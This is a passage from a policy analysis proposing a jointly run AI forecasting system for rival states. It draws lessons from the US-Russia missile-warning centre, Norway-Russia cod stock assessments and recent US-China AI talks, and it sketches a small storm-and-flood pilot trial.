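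Nobody has a casting vote under these rules, so either side can block any decision. States A and B could use the same structure to approve yearly versions, if they also agreed on what happens when the commission deadlocks. The old version would stay in use for its extra year, and a disputed forecast would appear as two figures. A 30-day procedure is far too slow for a forecast about next week.

### The missile-warning centre that never opened

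False alarms led to the plan for the joint centre. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share warning data, and their militaries prepared a temporary centre in case the year-2000 computer bug caused another false alarm.

Political conflict nearly ended even this plan. Russia pulled out when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000). The two defence ministers revived the plan on 13 September, after months of American persuasion.

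The temporary centre opened at an air force base in Colorado on 30 December and was due to run until 15 January. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators. The two sides had agreed to share only seven facts about a launch: its time, starting point and direction, the place and time of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. The Americans supplied all the electronic data. Russia would not contribute its own, though its officers could pass on information by telephone.

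The crews saw Russian forces fire three short-range missiles into Chechnya but saw no unexpected launches. The centre showed that officers from both countries could work a shift together, but their ability to resolve a false alarm was not tested because none occurred.

The permanent centre was far more ambitious. The memorandum of 4 June 2000 called for a site in Moscow that would receive warning data from both countries, with an initial term of ten years. It left taxes and customs duties for later and banned construction until the two sides had agreed who would pay for any damage. They then argued for years over whether Americans working in Russia should pay Russian taxes and be liable for accidents.

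A settlement for another project in autumn 2006 seemed to offer a solution, but by then a new dispute had started over American plans to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* (2007) quotes two unnamed Russian officials who linked the centre's future to the interceptors. Russia did not want to reveal technical details of its warning system to a country that was building defences nearby. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames liability and taxes for the failure to build the centre, but the long delay also allowed the missile-defence dispute to become an obstacle.

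The temporary centre needed no new Russian law, no Russian data and no building in Moscow, and everybody knew the 1 January deadline was fixed. States A and B can avoid many of the permanent centre's problems if each runs the system on its own machines in its own territory. If they want a jointly guarded room, they should settle taxes, visas and liability before they announce it.

### The fish assessments that continued

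Norway and Russia have kept up a shared scientific assessment of Barents Sea cod even as their relations have become much worse. Young cod grow up mostly in Russian waters and move to Norwegian waters to spawn, so neither country can assess the stock well alone. A joint commission has set quotas since 1976 for the fishery, which *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks* (Brown, 2026) values at nearly $3 billion a year.

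Until 2022, the scientific advice on the fish stocks shared by Norway and Russia came from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES). On 30 March that year, after the invasion of Ukraine, ICES suspended all Russian participation. According to ICES's *Arctic Fisheries Working Group (AFWG)*, ICES could then no longer assess the shared stocks, because the two countries collect the data together.

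Scientists from the two countries' research institutes took over the work in a bilateral group, the JRN-AFWG. They kept the methods that ICES had approved in 2021, so they did not have to negotiate a new model during a war. The institutes exchange primary survey data in agreed formats under the joint research programme in the Norwegian government's *Appendix 10*. Russia left ICES altogether in December 2025, but the group still produced its advice in 2026.

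The group also publishes changes to its methods. JRN-AFWG (2026) reports that a change to the cod model improved its fit to the data and slightly raised the estimate of the stock. Readers can therefore tell that part of the increase came from the new model rather than from growth in the stock.

Sanctions have strained the arrangement. In July 2025 Norway followed the European Union in sanctioning two large Russian fishing companies. Russia reserved the right to withdraw from the cooperation. It also suspended its part in some of the commission's working groups and scaled down research and the exchange of statistics, according to High North News' *Russia Downscales Parts of Fisheries Cooperation* (2026). The two sides still met in Istanbul in October 2026, their first in-person meeting since 2019 (Bye, *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027*, 2026). They set quotas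 for 2027 and, according to Sedova's *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год* (2026), approved a research programme for that year and extended the rules for managing cod and haddock.

The cod assessment has lasted largely because both countries need a quota every year and neither can calculate a reliable one without the other's data. A joint forecasting system would lack this protection, because either state could produce its own forecasts and no industry would have to stop work if the joint ones ended. States A and B could give themselves more reason to keep the system going by making the news store depend on both of them. For instance, each could supply ship positions that the other cannot easily collect.

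### Quoting only the forecasts that suit

The cod talks also provide a clear case of a government choosing the more convenient of two figures. For 2026, the joint group estimated that the spawning stock would be about 325,000 tonnes, below the safe level of 460,000. The agreed rule then reduces the fishing rate in proportion:

0.40 × 325,486 / 460,000 = 0.283.

At that rate, the group expected catches of 214,765, 270,953 and 322,601 tonnes over the next three years. The rule takes the average, so the advised catch was 269,440 tonnes.

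In the same report, the scientists also tested a gentler rule that cut the fishing rate only to 0.36, which gave an average of 315,033 tonnes. JRN-AFWG's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Northeast Arctic cod in 2026* (2025) notes that this was "not the agreed HCR" (harvest control rule) and that nobody was proposing it as a basis for management.

Russia's fisheries institute then proposed a quota of 315,033 tonnes. According to the trade-data company Tridge, the Russian fisheries agency argued that the joint advice underestimated the stock and relied on an uncertain model. SeafoodSource's *Norway, Russia agree on Barents Sea quotas for 2026 but tensions simmer* describes the final quota of 285,000 tonnes as a compromise. That quota was about a third of the way from the joint advice to the Russian proposal.

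| Year | Joint advice for cod (tonnes) | Agreed quota (tonnes) | Quota above advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 453,427 | 453,427 | 0% |
| 2025 | 311,587 | 340,000 | 9% |
| 2026 | 269,440 | 285,000 | 6% |
| 2027 | 312,667 | 325,000 | 4% |

The joint advice did not settle the quota in the last three years, but it probably kept the bargaining within a narrow range.

A forecasting system gives states many more opportunities to quote selectively. State A could quote the 8 per cent chance that its navy will board a ship and leave out the 40 per cent chance that its coast guard will. Three rules would make this harder. The states would publish all 1,000 forecasts at the same hour, so neither could hold any back. Each forecast about one navy would appear on the same page as the matching forecast about the other. And only a forecast made with the agreed settings could carry the system's name.

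The cod report clearly labelled its figure as exploratory, but Russia still used it. No rule can stop a minister from quoting one forecast in a speech, either. But Norwegian negotiators could look up where the figure of 315,033 tonnes had come from, and State B could do the same if State A quoted a forecast out of context. The states should therefore also record every experiment with different settings, even those they do not publish.

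### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons. The subject came up again at three meetings in 2026.

- In May, President Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
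- In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to establish the dialogue, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) puts it. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, reports CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
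- On 19 November they met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of this commits the two countries to a shared assessment of any danger, or to letting each other check a forecast. They can exchange views while keeping their evidence to themselves. An incident channel would have let American officials explain the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship, but Beijing would still have had to trust their explanation. The Shenzhen understanding requires a person to take part in the decision, but that person may be relying on a secret forecast.

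Other disputes may also hold up closer cooperation, as they did with the missile-warning centre. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators now handle most AI issues. It helps that these teams meet often, but a government could withhold cooperation on forecasts to win concessions on tariffs or chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip disputes remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

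### Laws that stand in the way

American chip rules are the most obvious legal obstacle. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. A third-country data centre with both kinds of chip might now need an American licence before Chinese engineers could use it to settle a dispute about training.

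The United States and China have also acted against each other's models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists American measures including a ban on Chinese models in the Defense Department's systems, similar bans at other agencies, and instructions to embassies to warn foreign governments about Chinese models. The United States has also used export controls to decide who can access the most capable American models. Chinese authorities have told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they say expose users to American surveillance, and China is moving towards keeping its best models closed.

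A jointly trained model could violate both sets of rules. An American official might be unable to install it because Chinese engineers wrote half the code, and a Chinese official might have the same problem with the American half. The two governments would need to exempt the system by name and list the offices that may run it. Publishing the weights, data and code might avoid some export restrictions, since American law has long exempted much published software, but lawyers would have to confirm that the exemption still applies to AI models.

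The 2000 memorandum also contains two clauses that rivals should not copy. One barred each side from passing the other's equipment or software to anyone else without written consent, and the other made all exchanged information confidential. Missile warnings may need such protection, but in a forecasting agreement the same clauses would let State A stop a neutral laboratory from rerunning a disputed forecast.

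### Why use a weaker system than one's own?

The main political objection is that neither government will rely on the shared system. State B's private system will have a newer model, secret intelligence and questions that State B did not have to negotiate with a rival. If the private system puts the chance of a boarding at 30 per cent and the shared system puts it at 8, State B's navy will prepare for 30. Officials may then stop reading the shared forecast, and funding for its yearly updates will soon end.

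The objection is right about State B's own decisions. A government should act on its best evidence, and a model trained from scratch on agreed documents will seldom be the best available. Combining the shared forecast with the private one might improve accuracy a little if their errors differ. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* reports an estimate by Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer, that combining the American and Russian warning systems would improve detection by 20 to 70 per cent over either alone. Two language models trained on much of the same news would gain less, because Blair's estimate concerned radars and satellites that watch different parts of the sky.

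The better reply is that State A can see the shared forecast too. Suppose State B sends warships to escort its freighters. State A has to guess whether State B fears a boarding or is preparing an attack. If the shared forecast gives a 25 per cent chance of a boarding, State A can see that the escorts are a reasonable precaution. If the chance is 8 per cent, State A learns that State B has either other evidence or another purpose, and can ask which. A private forecast of 30 per cent would not help State A interpret the escorts, because it has no reason to believe the number State B reports.

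A shared forecast also lets officials who want to avoid a confrontation cite a number that the other side's own computers produced that morning.

This reply doesn't help against a government that has already decided to attack, and such a government might even cite a low shared forecast to keep its rival calm. The reply also weakens as private systems improve. If both governments came to regard the shared model as out of date, its 25 per cent forecast would no longer make the escorts look reasonable to anybody. The shared system does not have to match the private ones, but it has to be good enough that a government would have to explain ignoring it.

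It is uncertain whether officials would use it this way. The cod talks are mildly encouraging, since Russia preferred another figure but settled closer to the joint one. But Russia needed an agreement to fish legally in Norwegian waters, whereas a navy can act on its own forecast without one.

### What a small first trial could contain

Two rivals could try out the procedures long before they trust each other with questions about war. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods for monitoring nuclear explosions, much of that time before governments agreed on the treaty that used them. AI changes too fast for such long testing, so Daley recommends short cycles of joint tests, which could begin as unofficial exercises.

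A suitable channel already exists between the United States and China. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since 2019. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Tsinghua centre scholars Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest joint pilot projects in disaster management, early warning for public health and forecasts of infectious diseases. They do not propose a shared forecasting system, but these would be good subjects for one. Storms and floods might be a better place to start than disease, because a government may hide an outbreak.

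A six-month trial could contain the following.

- One hundred questions about storms and floods, half from each side, all with settlement rules and a due date within the six months.
- An existing fully open model, such as the Swiss Apertus, so that neither side has to pay for training or trust the other's engineers to do it.
- A small news store, with perhaps 50 outlets that both teams download every hour.
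- Two university teams, each with its own machines. No equipment, staff or money would cross a border.
- A public record of seven facts for each forecast, as few as the officers in Colorado shared: the question, the hash of the version, the root of the news store, the seed, the number of runs, the probability and the time.
- One planned update halfway through, with both versions running side by side for a month.
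- Five drills in which a third party secretly alters a file on one team's machines, to measure how long the engineers take to find it.

At 50 runs per question, computing would cost each team about $100 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, or $1,000 if the chips ran at a tenth of their full speed. Nearly all of the budget would go to salaries.

The trial would be too small to show whether the forecasts were accurate. With 100 questions, the margin of error for comparing Brier scores would be about 0.013, three times as large as with a full year's 1,000 questions. The trial could still show how often two reruns match when one team uses American chips and the other Chinese ones, how many disputes the engineers settle before the deadline, and whether either side quotes the results selectively. If most reruns matched and the engineers found the altered files, a second trial could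 add ten questions about fishing boats and coast guards, and a third could include one about the two navies.
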